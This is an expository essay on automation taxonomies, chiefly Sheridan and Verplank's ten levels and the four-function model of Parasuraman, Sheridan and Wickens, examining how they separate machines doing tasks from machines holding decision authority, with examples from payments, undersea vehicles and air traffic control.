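# Automation taxonomies and decision authority

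## What is the difference between handing over a task and handing over a decision?

An automation taxonomy sorts machines by how much of a job they do and how much they leave to a person. Engineers and psychologists drew up the classic ones for settings such as aircraft and undersea vehicles, and people now also apply them to software that trades shares, removes posts or picks advertisements. Two are especially well known. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) presents a ten-level scale that runs from a person deciding everything to a computer deciding everything. A model published in 2000 by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divides automation into four functions. Both measure what machines do, but it is less clear whether people can use them to distinguish a machine that does a task from one that makes the decision.

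Suppose a company never has enough cash to pay all its suppliers' invoices at once. Every week a manager chooses which ones to pay, and a clerk types the amounts and account numbers into the bank's system. When the company buys software, it can use it to do the clerk's job, the manager's, both or neither.

| Who chooses the payments | Who enters them | What has moved to the machine |
|---|---|---|
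| Manager | Clerk | Nothing |
| Manager | Software | The task |
| Software | Clerk | The decision |
| Software | Software | Both |

If a manager chooses the order in which suppliers are paid and software enters the payments, a clerk may lose a job, but the suppliers are paid in the same order as before. The change that matters to a supplier waiting on an invoice is letting software choose the order, even if a clerk still types in the payments and a visitor might conclude that nothing had been automated.

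Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens define automation as a machine carrying out all or part of a function that a person used to perform or could have performed. Choosing payments and entering them are both functions in this sense. Three of the four arrangements therefore count as automation, so the term alone does not distinguish them.

Task substitution means that a machine does work that a person did, whoever decides what the work should be. Decision authority is the power to settle which option goes ahead. Choosing also involves work, and a machine can do that work without having the authority to decide. A manager choosing which invoices to pay reads them, compares due dates and estimates next week's cash. Software can replace this labour just as it can replace the clerk's. If the software sorts the invoices and flags the urgent ones, it takes over most of her reading, but she still decides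 as long as she can pick as she sees fit. The company could later change one setting so that the software's ranking goes straight to the clerk. She would then lose all her power to decide, even though the software would be doing hardly any more of her work than before.

### Task substitution at work

Labour economics has a developed theory of task substitution. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, break work into tasks, such as moving an object or resolving a discrepancy, and argue that computers can do those that a program can carry out by following explicit rules. Computers had taken over such work from bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators, and had made people more productive at the problem-solving that remained. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, place all the tasks in production on a line from N − 1 to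 N, with machines doing everything up to a point I. Automation raises I and displaces people from the tasks it passes, while new kinds of work raise N and bring people back in. In the special case where each task keeps a fixed share of the value produced, labour's share is N − I. The model has no variable for who decided that the work should be done, so the manager's choice of payments would be one more task on the line, like typing.

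The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), by the same three economists as the 2003 paper, describes how Cabot Bank, one of the twenty biggest in the United States, brought in cheque imaging and software that reads amounts. Downstairs, in deposit processing, machine operators had keyed in the amount on every cheque. By 1999 the software could identify about 57 per cent of the amounts, people keyed in the rest, and the bank needed 53 workers per million cheques, down from 67. The work involved hardly any decisions, because the amount on a cheque has a right answer and the operators had never had a say in whether the bank should pay.

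Upstairs, clerks dealt with the exceptions, the 3 per cent or so of cheques that needed individual attention because of problems such as overdrafts, stop-payment orders and doubtful signatures. A clerk who spotted a mismatched signature filled in a form, and the cheque could pass through three or four levels before it reached someone with the authority to decide. Managers reorganised the department so that one representative handled every exception on a customer's account. They planned this with imaging in mind but started before the imaging system was running. The representatives got broader jobs with more room for judgement, and the staff needed for 65,000 exceptions a day fell from 650 to 530. Imaging later reduced it to 470. Managers changed who made the decisions by redrawing people's jobs, and most of the productivity gain came with that change.

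### Who may decide, who does decide and who answers for it

The question "Who decides?" can have more than one correct answer in the same office. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A contract, a corporate charter, custom or the law can confer formal authority, but the holder often lacks control. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every payment, and she approves forty payments proposed by software without opening an invoice. She has formal authority over them but not real authority, although she could have rejected any of them. How much that unused power should count depends on what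 she knew and how much time she had.

When a company hands a decision to software, it can be hard to say who then makes it. Aghion and Tirole wrote about subordinates, who have careers and preferences. Payments software has an objective, which is a quantity its makers build or train it to maximise or minimise. If the finance director has it minimise late fees, it will pay the suppliers with heavy penalty clauses first, and a small supplier with no such clause may wait for months, though nobody at the company chose to keep that supplier waiting. It is accurate to call the software the decision-maker for any single payment, but rather misleading to call it that for the overall pattern, because the finance director's choice of objective shaped every payment.

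The option set, meaning the alternatives someone chooses from, matters as much as the objective. Aghion and Tirole quote the economist Herbert Simon's older definition of authority, in which a worker accepts a boss's choices only within a limited range of actions, the "area of acceptance". The clerk will enter any payment against a genuine invoice but will refuse to send money to the manager's cousin, so the manager's authority doesn't extend to that payment. Software can also narrow the manager's options by showing her only some of them. If two hundred invoices are due and the screen shows ten, she can choose freely among those ten but has no part in what happens to the other 190.

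A person can be accountable for a decision without having made it. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the payments office, the manager is the actor and the company's auditor is the forum. When the auditor asks why the small supplier went unpaid, the manager has to answer, even for the weeks when she approved the list without reading it. Her accountability for the payments is therefore weak evidence that she decided them.

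Authority can also pass from one person to another while the machine's share of the work stays the same. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, describes two manufacturers that spend about the same on the same kind of AI. In one, supervisors receive the system's recommendations and send instructions to the shop floor. In the other, operators see the recommendations directly and may act on them or override them. Espinal Maya treats the allocation of decision authority and the division of tasks as separate dimensions of a workplace. In a review of 120 papers, 14 directly addressed decision authority and 4 directly addressed the division of tasks. The review covers research on "human-centric" industry, so the counts are weak evidence about organisational economics at large, but they suggest that studies of AI at work have seldom measured either dimension directly.

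### From Fitts's lists to supervisory control

The engineers and psychologists who built the taxonomies started from a different problem, which was deciding what people should do and what machines should do. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), ten psychologists advising an American government board on the future of air traffic control, included two lists in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. They thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after years, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding fast and with force, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, computation and other deduction, and doing many things at once. But they warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would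 build.

The report treats judgement as an ability. It separately discusses whether the person who has it should also have the last word, in a passage about dividing responsibility among people. It recommends that pilots make on-the-spot flight decisions, because they can see their own altitude and fuel, and that controllers on the ground plan the flow of traffic, because they know the weather and schedules over a wide area. For choosing between people and machines, its main test was which would perform better.

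One of the report's proposals did affect authority, though Fitts and colleagues argued for it on grounds of safety. They wanted machines to monitor people, because people who watch a machine for hours grow bored and miss things. They recommended equipment that would make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Such equipment takes an option away from the controller, but the controller still picks among all the safe assignments, so it would be odd to say that the equipment decides where aircraft go. Whoever wrote the rule has the power to exclude the unsafe assignments.

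Function allocation, the practice of assigning each of a system's functions to a person or a machine, is traced to these lists. Read literally, they give designers a simple rule, which is to automate what the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reviews sixty years of criticism of that rule. Some critics held that people and machines complement each other and so should not be compared item by item. Others held that giving a function to a machine changes the work left for the person, often in ways the designer did not expect. Fitts himself called his list-making "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory of what designers do automate, mainly for the sake of performance, and cite a 1997 review that found it was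 still the most widely used technique of its kind.

Even if they are right, the rule covers only half of the payments office example. If software ranks invoices better than the manager does, the company has a reason to let it choose which ones to pay. The company may still refuse, or it may give the choice to software that ranks them worse than the manager because its staff don't want to spend Friday afternoons on invoices.

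Cheaper computers then made a middle arrangement practical, which engineers call supervisory control. A person instructs a computer and monitors it, the computer acts by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, and the person steps in when necessary. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report covered its use in undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. With one experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could press a series of buttons to program the removal of a nut from a bolt. The arm would grip the nut, turn it and pull. If the nut resisted with more than a set force, the arm would let go and turn again; if the nut came free, the arm would put it in a box. The computer then ran this loop alone, though the operator could take over by pulling on the control stick. On each pass the computer determined whether to turn again, and engineers reasonably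 called this autonomous decision-making. But the operator had supplied both options, the force threshold for choosing between them, and the goal.

In his undated short statement *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing faults, intervening and learning from experience, and compares studying that job to studying management. He also lists ways automation can alienate people from their work, including centralised management control, workers' loss of control and the abandonment of responsibility. The field's engineers therefore saw that automation could shift power, but they treated this as a hazard of automating badly, and their scales do not measure it.

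The ten-level scale and the four-function model come from this line of work. They were meant to help designers decide, for example, whether a mechanical arm should wait for the operator's approval, or which parts of a controller's job to automate and how far. People only later used them to find out who holds power, which is a different purpose. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. A designer of undersea equipment could usually ignore power because the operator and the operator's employer both wanted the nut off the bolt. The manager, the finance director and the unpaid supplier want different things, and measuring how much the software does doesn't show whose wishes it carries out.

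## What do Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels measure?

The ten-level scale ranks the ways a person and a computer can make a decision and carry it out. It is one table in Sheridan and Verplank's 188-page review of remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Most of the review covers other topics, such as sensors, propulsion, mechanical arms and programming languages.

### Working under the sea from a ship

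In 1966 the United States lost a hydrogen bomb in the sea off Palomares, Spain. The crewed submersible Alvin marked the bomb's position but got tangled in its parachute, and an uncrewed vehicle raised the bomb. *Superman*, Brooks and Sheridan's report on the experimental arm that took nuts off bolts, uses this story to show what remote vehicles could do. Within ten years the number of remote vehicles in use had grown from a handful to more than fifty. They were attractive because keeping people alive at depth was expensive and sometimes failed. For welding below about 40 metres, Brooks and Sheridan estimated that an uncrewed vehicle cost less per hour than any alternative, although human divers worked about four times as fast as mechanical arms.

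Operating an arm from a ship was hard because the operator depended on a camera and a communication link. Muddy water could block the camera's view, and the link could fail. A cable carries signals almost instantly, but its weight and drag are a problem at great depth. A vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second. At 6,100 metres, a depth that would bring 98 per cent of the ocean floor within reach, a signal takes about four seconds each way. An operator who steers the arm by hand therefore has to move it a little, wait to see what happened and then move it again.

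Brooks and Sheridan thought that a vehicle with an instant link would need very little autonomy, but that it should be able to continue its task, stop or return to the surface by itself if the link or the camera failed. Designers needed a way to describe the many arrangements between a person steering every movement and a robot working without any human help.

Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing control from trading it. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it when they work on it at different times. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) apply this distinction to cars in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. A steering wheel that pushes gently towards the middle of the lane while the driver steers is shared control. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front while the driver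 supervises, is traded control. They complain that even specialists call any arrangement "shared" if the automation is imperfect and the person still matters, although in many such arrangements the machine drives and the person only watches.

Neither word specifies who decides when control changes hands. The operator of the experimental arm could take over from the computer at any time, whereas an automatic emergency brake takes over from the driver without the driver's permission. Both are cases of trading, but the operator can initiate the trade in the first and the machine can in the second.

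### Ten levels and six powers

The ten-level scale is about decisions. The first two columns of the table below give the levels in roughly their 1978 sense. The other six columns list separately the powers that each level combines. Their headings are not Sheridan and Verplank's. A dash means the power has no separate use, because the person chooses the action and starts it.

| Level | What happens | Who produces the option set? | Who narrows it? | Who selects? | Who must approve? | Who can veto? | Who is told? |
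|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out | Person | Person | Person | – | – | – |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | Computer | Person | Person | – | – | – |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person can ignore | Computer | Computer, by suggestion only | Person | – | – | – |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not do | Computer | Computer | Computer | Person | Person | Person, beforehand |
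| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Computer | Computer | Computer | Person | Person | Person, beforehand |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | Computer | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Person, until time runs out | Person, beforehand |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and must tell the person what it did | Computer | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Nobody | Person, afterwards |
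| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | Computer | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Nobody | Person, on request |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides to | Computer | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Nobody | Person, if the computer decides so |
| 10 | The computer does the whole job if it decides the job should be done, and tells the person only if it decides to | Computer | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Nobody | Person, if the computer decides so |

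Levels 4 and 5 have identical entries in all six columns, and so do levels 9 and 10. Levels 4 and 5 differ in who carries out the action, which is a matter of task substitution. Levels 9 and 10 differ in who decides whether to do anything, a power that none of the six columns covers.

The 1978 wording is also ambiguous at some levels. At level 2, the computer works out the options but isn't required to list all of them. The person can choose freely from the list but has no say over what the computer left off, like the manager in the payments office who saw ten invoices out of two hundred.

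### One valve at four levels

Suppose pressure is rising in a pipeline on the sea floor. A vehicle beside it has an arm that can close a valve fully or halfway, or leave it open. The vehicle's computer reads the pressure and rates closing the valve halfway as the best option. An operator sits at a console on a ship above.

At level 4, the operator's screen shows the computer's choice, and she can start the arm that closes the valve or do nothing. At level 5, the screen shows the same choice with an "approve" button, and the computer runs the arm if she presses it. If she is on the telephone and misses the message, the valve stays open in both cases. Level 5 saves her some work, but she has the same control over whether the arm runs.

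At level 6 the computer announces that it will close the valve halfway in thirty seconds unless the operator stops it. If she is on the telephone and misses the announcement, the valve closes. The computer takes the same readings, makes the same choice and moves the arm in the same way as at level 5. The designer has changed only what happens when she doesn't answer, which shifts a good part of the decision to the computer without shifting any of the task. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an oil industry reference page, gives a revised version of the scale in which the computer acts "if human approves" at level 5 and "unless human disapproves" at level 6.

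At level 7 the arm closes the valve and the operator hears about it afterwards. She may be able to order the arm to reopen it, but that would be a new decision, made after the pressure in the pipe has changed.

The computer may receive no answer because the operator agrees, because she is busy or because her answer was lost. If the link fails at level 5, the computer does not close the valve because it has no approval. If the link fails at level 6, the computer closes the valve even if she pressed "stop" at once. Delay also weakens her veto. Suppose the vehicle is 6,100 metres down without a cable and allows ten seconds from when it sends its message. The message and her answer each take four seconds to travel, so she has two seconds to respond, which would be hard even if she were watching the screen and knew what she wanted.

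Level 6 can still be the better design. If a burst pipe would do far more damage than an unnecessary closure, the valve should close when nobody answers. But the designer who chose that default has then decided what happens whenever the operator doesn't respond. The scale omits the designer's decision because each level describes only the operator and the computer.

### What the upper levels rank

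From level 7 upwards, nobody on the ship has to approve the action and nobody can stop it. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the operator finds out. A report after a closure comes too late for her to change it, but she can ask an engineer to adjust the pressure limit before the next one. Being told also matters for accountability, because an operator at level 7 can explain to her employer what the vehicle did, whereas at level 9 she may not know that it acted.

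The ten-level scale therefore mixes several kinds of change. Going from level 4 to 5 moves some work to the computer, 5 to 6 removes the need for approval, 6 to 7 removes the veto, and the next two steps reduce what the person is entitled to know. These changes have no common unit, so the numbers only give an order, and it makes no sense to ask whether the step from 5 to 6 is bigger than the step from 8 to 9.

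Even the order of the levels is doubtful as a ranking of who has more decision authority. A level 2 system might offer the operator only two options, closing a valve fully or halfway, and omit keeping it open. A level 6 system might announce a closure an hour ahead to an operator who is watching and has a reliable link. The level 6 operator can keep the valve open, but the level 2 operator can't, at least through the options on her screen. The operator therefore has more power at the higher level of automation over what may be the most important choice.

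The scale also has no level at which the computer makes a decision and a person has to carry it out. At level 4 the person may refuse to carry out the computer's choice, and from level 5 upwards the computer carries it out itself. The scale therefore cannot represent the arrangement in the payments office in which software chose which invoices to pay and a clerk typed in the payments. Sheridan and Verplank had little reason to include such a level, since an undersea arm is meant to do the physical work.

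### The 1978 and 2000 wordings

Most people now know the scale from a more concise list of ten levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. Levels 5, 7, 8 and 9 mean much the same as in the original, but the other six changed.

| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the job up to handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help, and the person takes all decisions and actions |
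| 2 | The computer works out the options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not do | The computer suggests one option |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a restricted time to veto the action |
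| 10 | The computer does the job if it decides the job should be done, and tells the person only if it decides to | The computer decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the person |

Unlike the 1978 wording, the 2000 list distinguishes a computer that offers every option from one that offers a selection. Its level 6 requirement is looser for the designer, because two seconds could count as "restricted" time but not as the "plenty of time" in the 1978 wording.

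The change at level 1 matters more for telling tasks from decisions. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), a study of software for extracting information from text, prints the 2000 list but describes level 1 of the 1978 scale as a person doing everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. A system could therefore be at level 1 of the 1978 scale even if a machine did all the physical work. Examples are an arm that closes whichever valve the operator names and software that enters the payments a manager has chosen. Under the 2000 wording, neither system fits level 1, because the computer is helping, or level 2, because it offers no options. The 2000 list thus has no level that cleanly describes a machine taking over a task while a person still makes the decision.

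Sheridan and Verplank's level 10 includes a condition that the 2000 list drops, which is that the computer does the job if it decides the job should be done. *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018), which uses a version of the scale to classify programming tools, keeps this condition. At its top level the computer makes and implements a decision "if it feels it should", and the level below is the same without those words. So up to level 9 someone else has decided that there is a job to do and the computer decides how to do it, while at level 10 the computer can also decide not to do it. "Decides everything" in the 2000 list presumably includes this choice, but a reader could easily take it to mean only that the computer picks the action and nobody can interfere.

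The power to decide whether to act can be large, as when a regulator chooses which companies to investigate or an editor chooses which stories to pursue. It can also be as trivial as a household thermostat's, which turns the heating on if the room is too cold and leaves it off otherwise, without notifying anyone. Read literally, the 1978 scale puts the thermostat at level 10, although the householder chose the temperature and can change it at any time. The scale records that the device decides whether to run the boiler, but it cannot record who set the rule the device follows.

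The 1978 table also had a different layout. According to Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich, in *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2017), it had separate columns for human and computer functions, joined by arrows, so a reader could follow a request or an approval from one side to the other. The 2000 list has no such columns, and the computer is the subject of nearly every line. People who know only this version can easily take the levels as a measure of how advanced the computer is.

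*Human control of AI systems* describes the levels as a widely adopted way to assess human control of artificial agents, and says they have influenced how organisations think about how advanced an agent is. But a low level doesn't necessarily mean the software is primitive. A program that proposes a sophisticated repair and waits for approval is at level 5, while a thermostat is at level 10.

In some fields the upper levels are hardly used. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) sorted systems that help people explore data through interactive charts by their level of automation. It found only five of the ten levels, and at the highest of these the system acts by itself and then informs the person.

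### Is there one ladder?

Critics have also asked whether a whole machine can have a level. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 2013 report by a working group for the Federal Aviation Administration, the American air safety regulator. Several airlines had policies that defined levels of automation for their pilots as a simple hierarchy. After using them in training and in flight, the airlines concluded that the definitions assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". A pilot can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off separately. One pilot may steer by hand while the automatic throttle holds the speed, and another may control the speed by hand while the autopilot steers, but neither is clearly at a higher level. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use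 whichever combination suited the situation.

Oil drilling engineers had a similar experience. At a 2014 workshop, a software architect at the drilling company Schlumberger said that a technical group had been reviewing two sets of levels, including Sheridan and Verplank's, over its last five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the room found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked him to confirm this, he replied that the levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. Opinions from one room are weaker evidence than the airlines' experience, because the airlines had used their definitions daily.

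One defence of the scale is that these users applied it to something it was never meant for. The heading of the 1978 table limits it to a single elementary decision, and each of the many decisions in a cockpit can have its own level. The throttle may be at level 7 for small changes in thrust while the flight management computer is at level 5 for a change of route. Sheridan has also defended the scale, explaining in his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not, and never intended to give guidance on design. *Unsafe At Any Level*, a Communications of the ACM article attacking the similar levels used for self-driving cars, reports that he repeated in 2018 that his levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation".

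This is a good answer to the airlines, whose mistake was to rank whole cockpits. It is a weaker answer to Miller (2017), who argues that any set of levels divides a continuous, multidimensional relationship into blocks and treats everything inside a block as alike. In his example, an ordinary e-mail filter might delete one message without a trace, move another to a folder where the user can find it, and put a warning on a third. Someone could give each action its own level, but a single level for the filter would hide the difference between a message the user can recover and one that is gone.

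The defence also doesn't help with the mixture of powers, because that mixture appears within a single decision. The pipeline operator had only one decision to make about one valve, yet her approval, her veto and her right to be told changed at different steps. Splitting a job into smaller decisions gives each decision a level but doesn't separate the powers within it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split each job differently, by rating four functions separately.

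There is also some doubt about whether the levels track anything that matters for performance. Jamieson and Skraaning found that, of the 18 experiments in a pooled analysis of degrees of automation, only four had used participants other than students. They added an experiment with licensed nuclear power plant operators. Across these five experiments, routine performance rose with the degree of automation in one, fell in another and showed no relation in three. Five experiments are too few to settle the matter, and their tasks ranged from air traffic control to futuristic military scenarios, but mixed results are what one would expect if a step up the scale means different things in different places.

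### Replacing levels with interdependence

Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich propose that designers give up levels and instead study interdependence, or how people and machines rely on each other to do a job. A designer lists the steps of the job and asks who could do each one and who could help. She then asks what each side would need to observe and predict about the other, and how it could influence the other's actions.

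With the pipeline valve, the computer may be able to grip and turn the handle but be unable to recognise the right valve in muddy water. The operator may recognise it from the pipes around it. She therefore needs a way to point to the valve on the screen, and the computer needs a way to show her how hard the arm is pulling, in case the handle is about to break. The designer could not get either requirement from a level number. At level 5, the designer would know to include an approval button, but the button is of little use if the operator does not know which valve the arm is holding.

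This is better advice for building a vehicle, and it helps a little with authority, because an operator who cannot see what the computer is about to do, or cannot redirect it, has little real authority whatever her job description. But an analysis of interdependence starts from a shared job and identifies what would make it succeed. Suppose the operator wants to close the valve to protect the pipe, and her employer wants it open because every hour of lost flow costs money. Both could have the same view of the valve and the same ability to move the arm, and the analysis would not settle whose order the computer should follow.

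## What does dividing automation into four functions add?

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates a system separately on four functions, whereas the ten-level scale gives a decision a single rating. The functions are information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. They are based on a simple psychological account in which a person senses something, works out what it means, chooses a response and carries it out, all of which machines can also do.

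### Four functions and a profile

Air traffic control has examples of all four.

| Function | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathers, sorts and displays data | Electronic flight strips list aircraft in the order in which the controller should deal with them |
| Information analysis | Combines data and makes predictions | A display projects the path of one aircraft onto that of another approaching a converging runway |
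| Decision selection | Recommends or chooses an option | An arrival manager advises the controller how fast an incoming aircraft should fly |
| Action implementation | Carries out the chosen option | One key press hands an aircraft over to the controller of the next sector |

The arrival manager example comes from *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014), an article about classifying real aviation systems. The other examples come from the 2000 paper.

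Each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the four levels together are the system's automation profile. Parasuraman and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems. System A has moderate to high automation of acquisition and low automation of the other three functions, like a radar display that gathers and sorts the data and leaves the rest to the controller. System B has high automation of all four functions.

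Systems A and B show that profiles can differ, but they don't help much in telling tasks from decisions, because B takes over more of both. Comparing two systems that differ in only one function is more useful for that.

The paper provides no separate scales for acquisition, analysis and action. It says the ten levels can be adapted to these functions, and that the number of levels will vary. Save and his colleagues, working for a European air traffic research programme, had to write the scales themselves. After trying the scheme on 26 examples from aircraft and control rooms, they settled on five levels each for acquisition and analysis, six for decisions and eight for actions, not counting a manual baseline.

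Skipping this step can produce odd results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of software that completes an action the user has decided on (level 10) and then only suggests an insight from the data (level 4). The meaning is clear enough, but level 10 in the 2000 list is a computer that decides everything and ignores the person, so it can't describe an action the user chose.

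### When only the action level rises

Handing over an aircraft with a key press looks like task substitution alone. The controller decides that the aircraft should go to the next sector and the software transfers it, so the level of automation is low for decisions and high for actions. The levels are the same in the payments office when the manager chooses the invoices and software enters the payments. They are reversed if software chooses the invoices and the clerk enters the payments. The ten-level scale could not represent that reversed arrangement, so the four-function model improves on it here.

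A change to airliners' collision avoidance systems is a harder test. When another aircraft comes too close, the system tells the pilots to climb or descend. Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus connected the system to the autopilot so that the autopilot, if already on, flies the manoeuvre. On Save's scales, the decision stays at level 4 of 6 because the system chooses the manoeuvre in both versions, but the action rises from level 2 to level 6 of 8. Save disputes that the pilot is now "no longer in the loop", since the crew still monitor the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot.

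By connecting the systems, Airbus changed what happens when the pilots do nothing. Without the connection, the aircraft stays on course until they act, whereas now it climbs or descends unless they intervene. On the ten-level scale, this is the change from a computer that needs approval to one that acts unless someone objects, and the same change shifted a good part of the decision about the undersea valve. In the four-function model, it appears as a higher level of action automation, so judging by the profile, Airbus automated a task and left the decision alone.

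How much authority the pilots lost is debatable. Their procedures normally required them to follow the instruction anyway, so their formal authority hardly changed. Their real authority shrank a little, because a pilot who thinks the instruction is wrong could once refuse it by leaving the controls alone and now has to disconnect the autopilot in time. This may well be a good trade, since pilots are probably startled more often than they know better than the system. Still, an unchanged decision level doesn't prove that the pilots kept all their authority over the decision.

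### Filtering and the option set

Authority can also shift at the first of the four functions, before anyone starts to decide. Suppose a controller's screen shows forty aircraft and software highlights three that may need attention. She can still look at the other thirty-seven. If the software filters the display instead, she sees only the three. Parasuraman and colleagues classify both as information acquisition, but note that highlighting keeps the raw data visible while filtering may not. They draw this distinction because highlighting and filtering can affect human performance differently when the automation makes a mistake.

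The difference also affects who decides. A controller can't redirect an aircraft she doesn't know about, so filtering her information can limit her options. The same was true of the manager who saw ten invoices out of two hundred. Her system's level of automation would be high for acquisition and low for decisions, so its profile would suggest that it only saves her some reading.

If the software hides aircraft parked at a distant airport, the controller loses no option she would have used. A filter affects her authority when it hides something that would have changed her choice, and she can't discover that from what is left on the screen. She needs a way to turn the filter off and some reason to do so now and then. The profile includes the filter's level of automation, but not whether she has either of these.

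Such filters are harder to inspect in learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that people wrote. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that these systems select and combine data, discard outliers and estimate how uncertain the result is. Schrills and Franke think that this processing may shape a system's behaviour as much as the decision that follows. They offer their model to organise research and have not tested it as a theory, so their argument is a reason to examine the early stages but does not establish how much those stages matter.

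*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats, designed by researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO. The system is meant to keep the benefits of filtering without hiding anything permanently. Its four stages are observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which roughly match the four functions. Observing and orienting are highly automated, with the software filtering what the boats detect and proposing what each detection might be. Deciding is less automated. The operator can call up the detailed data and see everything unfiltered, with the important items highlighted.

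This restores the operator's options if she suspects that something is missing, but the unfiltered view is of little use to her if she doesn't. Van Tuijn and colleagues list over-reliance on the early stages among the drawbacks of their design. Their evidence for the design is also thin, since only two naval experts evaluated the mixed-level version, after two others had tried versions with a single level throughout.

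### Why a decision needs values

Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish analysis from decision more sharply. Unlike software that only infers what is going on, software that chooses an action has to rely on assumptions, explicit or implicit, about how good or bad the possible outcomes would be.

Suppose a program estimates a 5 per cent chance that two aircraft will pass too close to each other. That is analysis. To choose whether to turn one of them, the program also has to compare the harm of a needless turn with the harm of a missed conflict. Let p be the chance of a conflict, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of turning an aircraft for nothing. If a turn reliably prevents the conflict and otherwise costs nothing, turning is the better choice when

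p × M > (1 − p) × F

If a missed conflict is 99 times as bad as a needless turn, the program should turn the aircraft whenever p, the estimated probability of a conflict, is above 1 per cent. If a missed conflict is only nine times as bad, p has to be above 10 per cent. The same estimate of 5 per cent therefore leads the program to turn the aircraft in the first case but not in the second.

Whoever supplies M and F therefore has a large part in every choice the program makes, even if she has never seen either aircraft. She may supply them without knowing it. An engineer who writes "turn at 3 per cent" because it worked well in trials has in effect treated a missed conflict as about 32 times as bad as a needless turn.

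This is the paper's most helpful passage for distinguishing a task from a decision. An operator who receives an estimate can apply her own values to it, whereas a recommendation already reflects someone else's. She can reject the recommendation, but without seeing the estimate behind it, she can't easily tell whether she disagrees with the facts or the values.

The line is less clear in real systems, because software classed as analysis can also contain value judgments. Save describes tools that warn controllers of conflicts in advance. Some check only when a controller asks, and others issue alerts automatically. He classes both as information analysis, with the automatic alerts at a higher level. But an automatic alert needs a threshold, and whoever sets it has to weigh the harm of a missed conflict against the harm of a nuisance alert. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending,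 the software predicted their paths poorly, and the on-request tool worked better for controllers because it produced fewer nuisance alerts. Controllers still decided what to do about each automatic alert, but the threshold determined which conflicts the tool brought to their attention.

The level of decision automation can also affect how much discretion a person has in carrying out a decision. European researchers tested two versions of an arrival manager. One gave the controller a rough number of minutes that an aircraft should gain or lose, and she could choose how to do it, for example by slowing the aircraft or starting its descent early to delay it. The other gave her an exact speed and an exact time to begin the descent. In principle the exact version would have produced a more orderly stream of arrivals, but the controllers preferred the looser one because terrain and airspace layout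 often ruled out the ideal descent. They could depart from the exact advice only by ignoring the tool.

Even the looser advice reflected a judgement about which aircraft should wait. The controller had more say over how to delay an aircraft than over whether the delay was worthwhile, which is what an airline with a late flight would mostly care about.

### Choosing the levels

Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that a designer pick a possible level of automation for each function and first ask how it would affect the people working with the machine. It may change their mental workload, make them less aware of the situation, make them complacent about checking the machine, or erode their skills.

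Suppose research shows that people and the system perform better with decision automation at level 4 than with none, and worse above level 6. The designer then narrows the range from 4 to 6 by asking how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. She may have to repeat this process several times, and she also applies it to the other functions.

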